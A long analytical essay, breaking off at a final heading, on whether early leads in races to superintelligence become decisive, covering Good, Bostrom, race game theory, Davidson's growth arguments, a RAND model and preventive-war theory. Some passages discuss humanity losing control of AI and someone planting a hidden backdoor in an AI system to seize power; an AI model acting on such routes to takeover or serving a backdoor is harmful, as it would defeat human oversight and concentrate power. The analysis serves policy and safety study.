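# First-mover advantage in races to decisive action, and whether benevolent actors win them

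## What the race is for, and what "benevolent" means

First-mover advantage is the gain from being earlier than rivals, apart from any gain from being better than they are. Economists mostly study it in markets, where a latecomer can still copy a product and win customers back. Writers on AI strategy, along with some philosophers and game theorists, study races to a technology so powerful that whoever has it first could settle the outcome for everyone else. They usually mean superintelligence, artificial intelligence far beyond human ability.

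Suppose two AI developers are trying to build such a system, and one is about three months ahead. The people running each believe whoever finishes first will be able to dictate terms to the other, including whether it may keep running its computers. Preferring to set those terms rather than accept them is enough reason to race, even for a developer with no wish to rule anyone. Each week that either developer spends on a safety test could then change who finishes first.

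Influential people hold this belief. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) found many readers in government, thinks that with fast enough progress "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The AI company Anthropic told investors in a pitch deck that whichever firms trained the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) includes both remarks in its collection of expert statements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives examples of similar talk from states, quoting President Trump ("WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!") and a congressional commission that in 2024 called for a Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI),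 meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at most cognitive tasks. The paper argues that the race is a bad bet even for a country that expects to win, because that country may be overtaken, set off a war, or lose control of the AI it builds.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's race

The belief combines an argument about growth with an argument about rivals that appeared about half a century later. The statistician I. J. Good made the growth argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave the reasoning more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines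 is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who popularised the idea in the 1990s, quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*, along with Good's forecast that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, which counts against Good's sense of timing but not against the argument about design.

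Good's passage describes a machine and its makers but no competitor, though Good did want the machine early, for the sake of human survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered competition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether a single project might get far enough ahead to dictate the future. He called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage in technology and other resources large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Katja Grace's summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading guide to the book, says that the outcome depends on the gap between the leading project and the next. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the gap was between a few months and a few years. If progress accelerates, a project that starts only a little later can still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

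The same lead in time can mean very different leads in capability. If capability doubles once a year, a three-month lead makes the front-runner about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the front-runner eight times as capable. Whether AI progress will ever be that fast is a question for growth theory. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest note to Grace's guide, doubted that a small group could profit from such rapid progress. He argued that technologies usually spread before their inventors can exploit them alone, and estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggested that advocates of racing seem to picture some level of capability at which the holder dominates anyone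 one level below, but that development may be continuous enough that no single step does that.

### Having the advantage, using it, keeping it

Bostrom treats decisive strategic advantage as a capacity, which its holder may leave unused. The blogger Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, would rather build willingness into the definition. A terrorist group might see a pathogen that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few as a route to power, but a democratic government could not. Pimpale therefore counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. That definition is sensible for listing threats. Bostrom's separation of capacity from willingness works better for asking whether benevolent actors win, because scrupulous actors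 give up advantages that only the ruthless would use, and a definition that includes willingness doesn't count this as a loss.

A decisive strategic advantage is hard to achieve in any case. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology able to win the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination can be much harder than destruction, since the dominant party may also have to be safe from every later attack. Mateusz, who wrote about this at Convergence Analysis, points to American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and to North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have repelled every attempt at contact. The island is a weak example, as Mateusz partly concedes, because no industrial state has much to gain there. The wars are better evidence that a stronger power can still fall well short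 of control.

In a decisive action, one actor uses its advantage to settle who controls the outcome, in a way that others cannot reverse. It need not be an attack. Pimpale's examples include an enforceable treaty that puts advanced AI under one international project and strongly punishes defectors. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined "pivotal act" for a well-intentioned version, in which the makers of an aligned AI (one that pursues the goals they intended) use it to halt every competing and possibly unsafe project.

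A race to decisive action might lead to a singleton, a world with one decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could overthrow, or a single moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. A singleton can therefore form without a race or a winner. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, and he saw attractions in this, since a single top authority could end arms races and other problems of global coordination. But he also saw that a bad singleton, unlike a badly governed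 state, would have no neighbours that could overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants.

Bostrom added that surveillance and other security technology might make a singleton "perpetually stable". Such stability is lock-in, a situation that those in power can maintain indefinitely. Winning the race does not guarantee lock-in, because a leader could shut down its rivals this year and still lose control twenty years later.

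### Good aims, carefulness and competence

People who hope the good side wins want a winner that would use its victory for the good of people in general. They usually also assume that it would be careful, accepting delay to lower the risk, and competent enough to get the result it intends. An actor can have any one of these traits without the others.

Suppose the follower in the race above is a laboratory whose founders sincerely intend to give the benefits away. A rival is three months ahead, so they cut six months of planned testing to two weeks, and nobody on the staff can tell whether the system has the goal they tried to give it or one that resembled it during training. Their aims are good, but they are neither careful nor competent. Now suppose the security service of a dictatorship waits two years, tests everything, and ends up with a system that obeys it perfectly. In a race model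 that measures only the probability of finishing without a disaster, the security service would score far higher than the laboratory, even though most people would be worse off if the security service won.

It can also be unclear whose aims count. Bostrom distinguished the group that works on a project from the group that controls it. Amadori and colleagues observe that control could change hands after the race ends, since an engineer or a cyberattacker might plant a hidden backdoor that lets a few people seize the system and, with it, the state. The good intentions of a company's founders would then be poor evidence of how the system will be used.

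The race raises three questions: whether an early lead becomes decisive and permanent, who gets the lead, and what kind of actor that is. If an early lead does become decisive and permanent, the other two questions matter more, but they remain unanswered. Mateusz divides the case for an American race to superintelligence into four claims: that AI could give a superpower decisive strategic advantage; that it would be good for the United States to hold that advantage; that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment; and that racing is still its best option once China and others respond. Public debate usually concentrates on whether to race and treats the other claims as background assumptions. These include the claim that American victory would be good, which is the only one of the four that concerns benevolence.

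### Why two developers who would both prefer to slow down may not

The trap can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each choose to race or go slowly, and each values the outcomes at 4 if it races alone, 3 if both go slowly, 2 if both race, and 1 if it goes slowly while the other races. Against a slow rival, racing yields 4 instead of 3. Against a racing rival, it yields 2 instead of 1. Each developer therefore races whatever it expects of the other, and both end with 2 when they could have had 3. Both racing is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

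Small changes in the stakes can change which outcomes are stable. Suppose the danger of losing control lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Going slowly is now the best reply to a slow rival, but racing is still the best reply to a racing one. There are therefore two equilibria, and which one the developers reach depends on whether they trust each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar distinction between races involving two states, based on the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about the technology. In its "Preemption" case, a race is the only stable outcome, while in its "Trust" case, the obstacle to avoiding a race is coordination.

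These numbers can hold even when every developer means well. Confidence in its own benevolence can make the dilemma worse, because a developer that expects to use victory for everyone's benefit, and distrusts its rival, has a strong reason to rank racing alone above every other outcome.

### What experts believe about the prize

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power, because automated AI research would make its lead impossible to close and new weapons would let it disarm its opponents easily. They also believe the AI's operators will be able to control it. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely share these expectations about speed and power, but they expect humanity to lose control of the AI and die out or be permanently subjugated. Adherents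 of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work and speed up science while leaving separate states and a recognisable economy in place.

The paper names three people who fit a single category "relatively cleanly". It places Aschenbrenner, its main source on dominance, under that doctrine. Yudkowsky, who puts the risk of extinction above 95%, belongs under extinction, and the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who puts that risk at zero, belongs under replacement. Others are harder to place. The paper assigns essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to replacement, but Amodei also appears under the other two doctrines. Its account of dominance cites the same Amodei essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, for the plan that a coalition of democracies should turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage, and its account of extinction lists his 10–25% estimate of catastrophe.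 The paper notes that many experts hedge.

The paper is a useful summary of positions but has little value as a measure of opinion, since it gives no sample size and no rule for choosing whom to quote. Its 101 references include essays, interviews, social-media posts and Wikipedia pages. Two of its four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and two work at the AI company Conjecture. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. That result is relevant to the explosion, but it doesn't show how many of the experts expect one developer to become dominant.

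The distinction between dominance and extinction matters most for the hope that a benevolent actor might win. If the extinction doctrine is right, somebody still finishes first, but the winner's aims make no difference because nobody would be able to carry them out.

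## When an early lead becomes decisive: growth and diffusion

An economy grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year. If two economies of size 1 and 0.8 both grow by 3% a year, the first starts out 1.25 times as large as the second and is still 1.25 times as large a century later. When two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, being ahead doesn't help the leader increase its relative lead.

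Growth is superexponential when the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets larger. A simple version is

dY/dt = aY²

where Y is the size of the economy and t is time in years. The growth rate is then aY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If a is 0.1 a year, the larger economy starts out growing at 10% a year and the smaller one at 8%. An economy that starts at size Y₀ follows the path

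Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t)

which gives these sizes:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 |

The smaller economy is doing well by any ordinary standard, having almost quintupled in ten years. It always reaches each size two and a half years after the larger one did. The ratio between them rises so sharply only because the larger economy now grows so much in two and a half years.

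Under the formula, the larger economy becomes infinitely large in year 10. Real growth would meet limits before then, such as shortages of energy or minerals, or running out of things to invent. Suppose both economies have to stop at size 100. The leader gets there after 9.9 years and the follower after 12.4, and from then on they are equal. Superexponential growth can therefore produce an enormous lead that disappears when the follower reaches the same limit, unless the leader does something in the meantime to make it permanent.

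The size of a lead in AI likewise depends on the speed of progress. A four-month lead is a factor of 2 if capability doubles every four months, and about 400 if it doubles every two weeks. That factor applies only to the quantity that is doubling, so 400 times as much effective computing power may not give 400 times as much economic or military strength.

### Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the rest

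In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this reasoning to countries. He asks whether the leader in AI could grow to produce more than 99% of world output, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and an economy eight times the size of another has tended to stay about eight times the size. Davidson expects AGI, together with robots that can do physical work, to change this. An economy could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output to spend on still more workers.

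For one country to become almost the whole world economy this way, output would eventually have to double every couple of years. Davidson thinks factories and computing could in the end double in weeks. He also says most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, and if they are right, the argument fails at its first step.

Most of Davidson's essay raises objections to his own idea, starting with trade. Countries that trade freely grow as a bloc, so a United States with 25% of world output could not outgrow a bloc made up of the other 75%. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output before it could safely cut the others off. The United States and its allies already have that much between them. Davidson thinks the United States might get there on its own, because Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he puts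 the American share after a similar rise at about 70%. (A share can't rise eightfold from 25%, but if a country's output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would go from 25% to about 73%.)

No country is self-sufficient. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, leaving the leader's share of the total unchanged. An economy whose output doubled every year would need about nineteen months to recover, and one whose output doubled every week would need eleven days. A leader might accept that loss, use the threat of it to get trade terms that preserve its growth advantage, or separate its economy gradually. The assumption that every country suffers equally weakens this argument,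 because a leader that specialises in AI and depends on foreign machinery could easily lose more than its partners.

Outgrowing the other owners also sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal owners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and people who foresee this may refuse to begin. Davidson finds the objection interesting but thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together. The risk is smaller for a single country, because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

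### Why followers usually catch up

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader has to make. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks that when OpenAI announced its o1 model, just publishing a graph of how performance rose with computing time made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can also train their own models on its output, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

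The leader's own firms would spread the technology further. AI that does mental work is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete for foreign customers, with their systems telling German workers, for example, how to use German machines to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block its own companies' profitable sales, and Chinese competitors might then take the business.

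Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion, and that there are two likely ways this effort could come about. The United States and its allies might extend their controls on AI chip exports until authoritarian countries fell hopelessly behind. Or a small group might seize power, use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy, and forbid any trade that helped other countries catch up.

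Davidson's condition for a lead becoming decisive also affects what kind of actor ends up with one. He notes that an American government that shut out other democracies to dominate them would make everyone poorer, including Americans, and offend values that many Americans hold. The more a leader cares about other people's prosperity, the more reason it has to let its technology spread, even though this shrinks its lead. Excluding only dictatorships would be easier to justify, and perhaps easier to organise.

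### Turning a temporary lead into a permanent one

Davidson's second argument is about resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If only one country could collect the rest, it could end up with more than 99.9% of the energy in the solar system.

It is unclear whether a leading country could claim a larger share of space than its share of world output. If the United States produced 60% of world output, other countries might be able to claim 40% of space and would have good reason to insist on it. But Davidson points out that even a proportional division could matter a great deal. Suppose superexponential growth has taken one country to 90% of world output. The others would otherwise catch up once technology reached its limits, as the smaller economy did in the example above. But if the leader claims 90% of the solar system before then, the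 others can match its technology and still have, together, only a ninth of its resources.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, which he calls unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before the monopoly ended. He puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he estimates a doubling time of about one year for the period just after AGI. At that rate, the same growth would take nearly nine years, and the rest of the world would be adding capital too. He later revised the essay to say that the relevant starting point is the end of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software,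 and that this makes fast enough doubling more plausible. A government would have obvious security reasons to step in well before the company held most of the world's capital.

### Could diffusion stop once AIs do the research?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thinks Davidson overrates diffusion. Reverse-engineering a foreign product takes months or years. If the leader's research has become a hundred times faster, the copy will be obsolete before it is made. Kokotajlo also expects leaks to become rare. Today thousands of people at AI companies know things worth stealing, and some of them change jobs, talk to friends or spy. Once AI systems do the research, hardly any people will know the secrets, and the leader's superior AI will make its computers much harder to hack.

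Davidson replied that followers will have AI too, and that copying should speed up at least as much as invention, since those who copy start with more clues. He also doubted that spies and hackers account for much diffusion compared with products and publications.

Much of this disagreement came from different assumptions about the follower. Davidson imagined that both sides had advanced AI, while Kokotajlo imagined human engineers, or AI several months out of date, competing against superintelligence. Suppose a product takes a year to copy at human speed, and the leader's research runs at a hundred times the normal pace. Unaided engineers would finish copying it after the leader had made a hundred years of ordinary progress. Engineers with AI that made them ten times faster would finish in about five weeks, but the leader would still have made ten years of progress by then. Only followers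 whose AI was nearly as good as the leader's could keep the gap small.

Davidson partly agreed. He accepted that in a very rapid explosion a six-month gap might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster, and that Germany, if it relied on Chinese AI, might then copy too slowly. But he expected the software explosion to level off, after which followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. If building new industry still took many years after that, followers would have time to catch up. Firms such as ASML could also bargain, because they could refuse the leader's terms and wait six months for a rival. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligent system could buy such a firm, hire away its staff or suppliers, or steal its data. He also expected the industrial expansion to overlap with the software explosion, so the leader might control over half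 of all useful capital before anyone caught up.

His case seems strongest where one organisation in the leading country controls the best AI and keeps it at home. If several companies sell nearly equal systems to anyone who pays, a German manufacturer can use the leader's own AI to copy the leader's products. Diffusion between countries therefore depends partly on competition within the leading one. The speed of research also matters less if factories can't keep up. Neither man has evidence from an economy of this kind.

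### When a model makes a lead last

Sytsma (2026) tries to state formally the conditions under which an early lead becomes decisive in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. The title refers to a lead that widens by itself until a follower can no longer restore the balance on any useful timescale. As with Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, the holder may choose not to use it.

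The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and then the head start fades. If hardware is plentiful, what happens next depends on two equations:

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

x is the gap in technology and z the gap in deployment, both measured in logarithms, so zero means equality. A negative λₓ means that copying closes the technology gap, and at −0.14 a year copying alone would halve it in about five years. A negative λ_z means the same for deployment. The other two terms, β and ρ, favour the leader. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how much its use of AI increases as the AI improves.

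The gaps close if λₓ + λ_z is below zero and λₓλ_z is greater than βρ. Suppose both λ terms are −0.2, so that λₓλ_z is 0.04 and either gap on its own would halve in about three and a half years. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.9, βρ is 0.81 and the lead grows without limit. In the second case, each gap would still shrink on its own, but use improves the technology, and better technology increases use, faster than copying can erode either advantage. A lead can therefore become decisive in this model even if AI never speeds up its own development.

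If λₓ is instead positive, the wider a technology gap is, the faster it grows. Sytsma uses this case to represent an intelligence explosion. Because x is a logarithm, the ratio between the blocs rises faster than exponentially, much as in the example with two economies.

Scarce hardware slows the leader, because AI adds nothing to a country's output without chips to run it. But a richer leader can spend its extra income on more chips and power stations, which allow more use, more learning and more income. If that loop is strong enough, the shortage protects the leader by holding the poorer bloc back for longer. Slow investment in ordinary capital, by contrast, mostly makes income gaps widen later.

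Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about 21% of the runs, the blocs converged. In about 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining 28%, the blocs diverged so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included a self-reinforcing technology gap, and they took about ten years on average to reach it. Nearly all the others depended on reinvestment in hardware.

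Most of the divergence in these runs comes from the range Sytsma chose for λₓ, so the shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which means about five-eighths of the runs assumed a self-reinforcing technology gap from the start, and in this model any such gap rules out convergence. Sytsma based the upper end on the assumptions that automated research quadruples the pace of software progress, that half of this progress matters to technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after the follower copies the leader. No data supports that last figure, which is the point Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about.

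The length of the head start had a large effect on how wide the gap became. Where investment adjusted quickly, lengthening the head start from three months to 24 raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%. The share of runs that converged stayed near 20% regardless of the head start. This is not very surprising, because in equations like these the strength of the feedback determines whether a gap grows or shrinks, whatever its initial size. Strong enough copying will therefore erase even a two-year lead, while a three-month lead may become decisive if copying is too weak.

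Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was already five times as rich. One package of measures limited the leader's access to computing power and its ability to build more. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6.2% of cases with one. Limiting the leader's foreign markets worked less well in both kinds of case. Acting earlier generally helped, and it helped a lot in explosion cases.

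The model leaves out several things that could change its results. It has no trade between the blocs beyond capital flows, no alliances against the leader and no failures to control the AI, and it treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. It also keeps the rate of catch-up constant however far behind the follower is. Countries that are far behind have more to copy, which is how Davidson explains the rapid growth of Japan and China. Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up became faster as the gap widened, the gap could become very large but finite instead of growing forever.

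### The White House and a second "Great Divergence"

Historians call the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world the Great Divergence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, asks whether AI will cause a second one. The council presents "American AI dominance" as the administration's aim and counts more than $470 billion of private AI investment in the United States from 2013 to 2024, compared with roughly $50 billion in the whole European Union.

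The council, however, excludes AGI from its main analysis, and so leaves out the mechanism on which Davidson's argument depends. Most of the estimates it collects are of one-off increases in output of about 1% to 45%, generally over ten years. If the United States gained the full 45% and every other country gained nothing, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 33%, still well short of the half that Davidson requires. The exception in the council's list is a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and output grows by 45% a year.

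The council also praises Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, whose members grew by 2.5% a year on average between late 2022 and late 2025, compared with 1.1% for the G7 group of rich democracies. This comparison gives little evidence about AI's effects, because the members range from Japan to Qatar, and Qatar joined only in January 2026, after the period in question. CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence* makes the paper sound more certain than it is. It describes the paper as arguing that AI is likely to widen the gap between countries, but the council introduces divergence as a question and stresses how uncertain the effects are. The council's figures support the claim that the United States is ahead in investment, but they don't show that the lead will grow by itself.

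### The military route

A leader that could disarm its rivals might not need to outgrow them. Aschenbrenner bases his case for this on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 or 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead and 31 tanks lost, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks.

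Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's lead of 20 or 30. His claim that a lead of months could suffice depends on a faster intelligence explosion, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few months. He thinks such a system might hack an opponent's forces and shut them down before the leader had built many new weapons.

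Sytsma notes that Kokotajlo made a related argument in 2019, that a decisive advantage could emerge even if technology improved gradually and continuously. A leader can be many small steps ahead if everyone is taking them quickly. A decisive lead is therefore possible even if, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in questioning the case for racing, no single step in AI may be large enough to give dominance. Kokotajlo suggests that for much of the past century a military lead of 20 years, or at most 40, would have let a small country defeat a large one. If progress became a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years at the old pace.

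That conversion treats designs as weapons. An army that is 50 years ahead also has 50 years' worth of factories, stocks and trained crews. If a leader's research ran a hundred times faster but its physical capital doubled once a year, as in Davidson's estimate, after six months it would have 50 years of new designs but only about 1.4 times as many factories to build them in. Some of the designs would need materials or machine tools that did not yet exist. Kokotajlo would reply that superintelligent systems could improve production too. He thinks there is a more than 5% but less than 50% chance that they would design and build something like self-copying nanomachines in under three months. If industry moves that fast, the objection is much weaker. Otherwise, the follower has time to improve its own AI before the leader can produce the new weapons in quantity.

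Finished weapons also need fuel, spare parts, transport and bases, and they have to reach their targets. Mouse-sized drones may be hard to detect, but the leader must carry millions of them across an ocean and keep them powered while they look for missile launchers. Hacking avoids much of this, so the claim about months depends heavily on it. The effect of hacking would be hard to predict, since the leader would know little about the systems its rival keeps disconnected from outside networks. Even a complete battlefield victory may settle less than Aschenbrenner's comparison suggests. The coalition of 1991 drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, but the Iraqi government stayed in power for another twelve years.

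A decisive lead over a nuclear-armed rival would have to be much larger than the one over Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear deterrent, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Each of these may be possible in time, but the attacker has to succeed against almost every weapon at once, on the first attempt, without a full rehearsal. If the rival had 500 usable warheads, a strike that disabled 99% of them would leave five, enough to destroy several cities. The leader's AI might estimate a 99.9% chance of destroying each warhead, but even if those chances were independent, there would be about a 40% risk that at least one survived. The chances probably wouldn't be independent, because one mistaken assumption about how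 the submarines behave could leave the whole fleet intact.

Deterrence is less effective against a rival that pulls ahead through economic growth. A country can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent its own destruction, but it would be much harder to credibly threaten war over a rival doubling its economy every year and ending chip exports. A follower that understood where such growth was leading might instead turn to sabotage while it still could.

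## Why a leader might act first, and what would make the result last

A state or company with a decisive strategic advantage can choose not to use it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons, although some prominent people urged it to. Whether a leader in AI would show the same restraint depends partly on what it expects to happen if it waits.

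Suppose a leader thinks it has a 60% chance today of shutting down every rival project. If followers are copying its technology fast enough to cut that chance to 40% in six months, the leader has a reason to act now. If its lead is growing and the chance will be 95% in six months, it does better to wait. Even with a one-in-five risk of losing the lead to theft or sabotage while it waits, its chance is still 76%. Copying makes a lead less likely to last, but it also gives the leader a stronger reason to use the lead quickly.

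### Promises a stronger rival can't make

Followers also have limited time to act. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained why a declining state might attack a rising one even if both know exactly how strong they are and neither wants war for its own sake.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, and both discount the future so that owning all of it forever is worth 10 today. Each would lose 2 by fighting a war, and the winner would take everything. This year each has an even chance of winning, so each values a war at 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. Next year the rising state's chance will be 80%, so the declining state would value a war at 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 and would give up everything rather than fight. The most the rising state can offer for peace this year is all of this year's 1. Since 3 is more than 1, the declining state attacks now.

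Both would have preferred a permanent 60–40 split, which is worth 6 to the rising state and 4 to the other. But the rising state can't credibly promise to keep paying the 40% once it is strong enough to stop. Fearon's general condition for a preventive attack is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the value of next year relative to this one (0.9 in the example). The left side comes to 0.22 and the right side to 0.02.

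In this model, the declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack. It knows its rival's motives perfectly, so the rival's reputation for good intentions would not remove the problem unless the rival wanted to keep its promises even when nobody could enforce them.

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over strategic territory share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate the declining one with a larger share of what they divide each year. A rapid intelligence explosion would leave little time for such compensation.

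*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. Ordinarily a state that breaks a treaty risks losing trade and allies, but nobody could punish a state that held a decisive strategic advantage. The post estimates that a country that develops superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining such an advantage. It suggests that promises could be made believable by AI lie detection for leaders, or by a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country disempower others. Such a superintelligence would work only if rivals could check that it would refuse and that its owners could not retrain it.

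Fearon describes an older remedy, in which the rising state gives away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours make compensating gains. A leader in AI could similarly share chips or access to its models, though this would shrink its lead.

### Fear that the other side is about to move

Pre-emption means acting early because a rival seems about to act. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can trust a truce. For states, he finds that no peaceful division is stable if the advantage of striking first exceeds the combined harm that war would do to both sides. If a state would win 70% of the wars it starts but only 30% of those its opponent starts, the advantage is 40% of the prize. If war would do each side harm equal to 15%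 of the prize, the total of 30% would be too low to keep the peace. At 25% each, the total of 50% would leave a narrow range of workable bargains. Fearon doubts that this mechanism has often caused wars by itself, and thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

In a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) asks whether mutual fear can reinforce itself. In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence. The chapter first appeared as a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958).

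Schelling's first result is reassuring. Suppose each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0, and being attacked by surprise at −0.5. If there is a 20% chance that the other side will attack for no good reason, holding back is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, while attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Attacking becomes the better choice only when that chance exceeds 50%. If both sides know that both risks are below that level, neither attacks, even if each considers what the other might fear.

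The result is different when each side relies on an imperfect warning system. A side that grows more afraid will accept weaker evidence that an attack has begun, which makes it more likely to attack in response to a false alarm. Its opponent sees that risk rise and lowers its own standard of evidence. These adjustments can level off, or each can keep prompting another, so that the risk continues to rise.

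AI developers depend on warnings about their rivals' progress, such as rumours, job moves, leaked test results and chip purchases. A company that hears its rival is a month from superintelligence may cut its own testing short, and the rival may take this hurry as proof that the company is close too.

Schelling also found that a player can gain by limiting its own power to surprise. If two partners who distrust each other want separate padlocks on a shared vault and one can't afford a lock, the other should buy it for him. For the same reason, a leading AI company might let a rival's inspectors see what it is training. This could backfire if the inspectors found a larger lead than they expected, which might strengthen the case for a preventive attack.

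According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, a state acting pre-emptively would launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI before its rival could. The article concludes that rational states will ignore the risk of extinction, because both sides bear the risk while only the winner gets the prize. But if a state expects its own system to destroy it, winning is worth less to it, and in the earlier example of two developers, a reduction of that kind was enough to make mutual restraint possible.

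### Reasons to hold back

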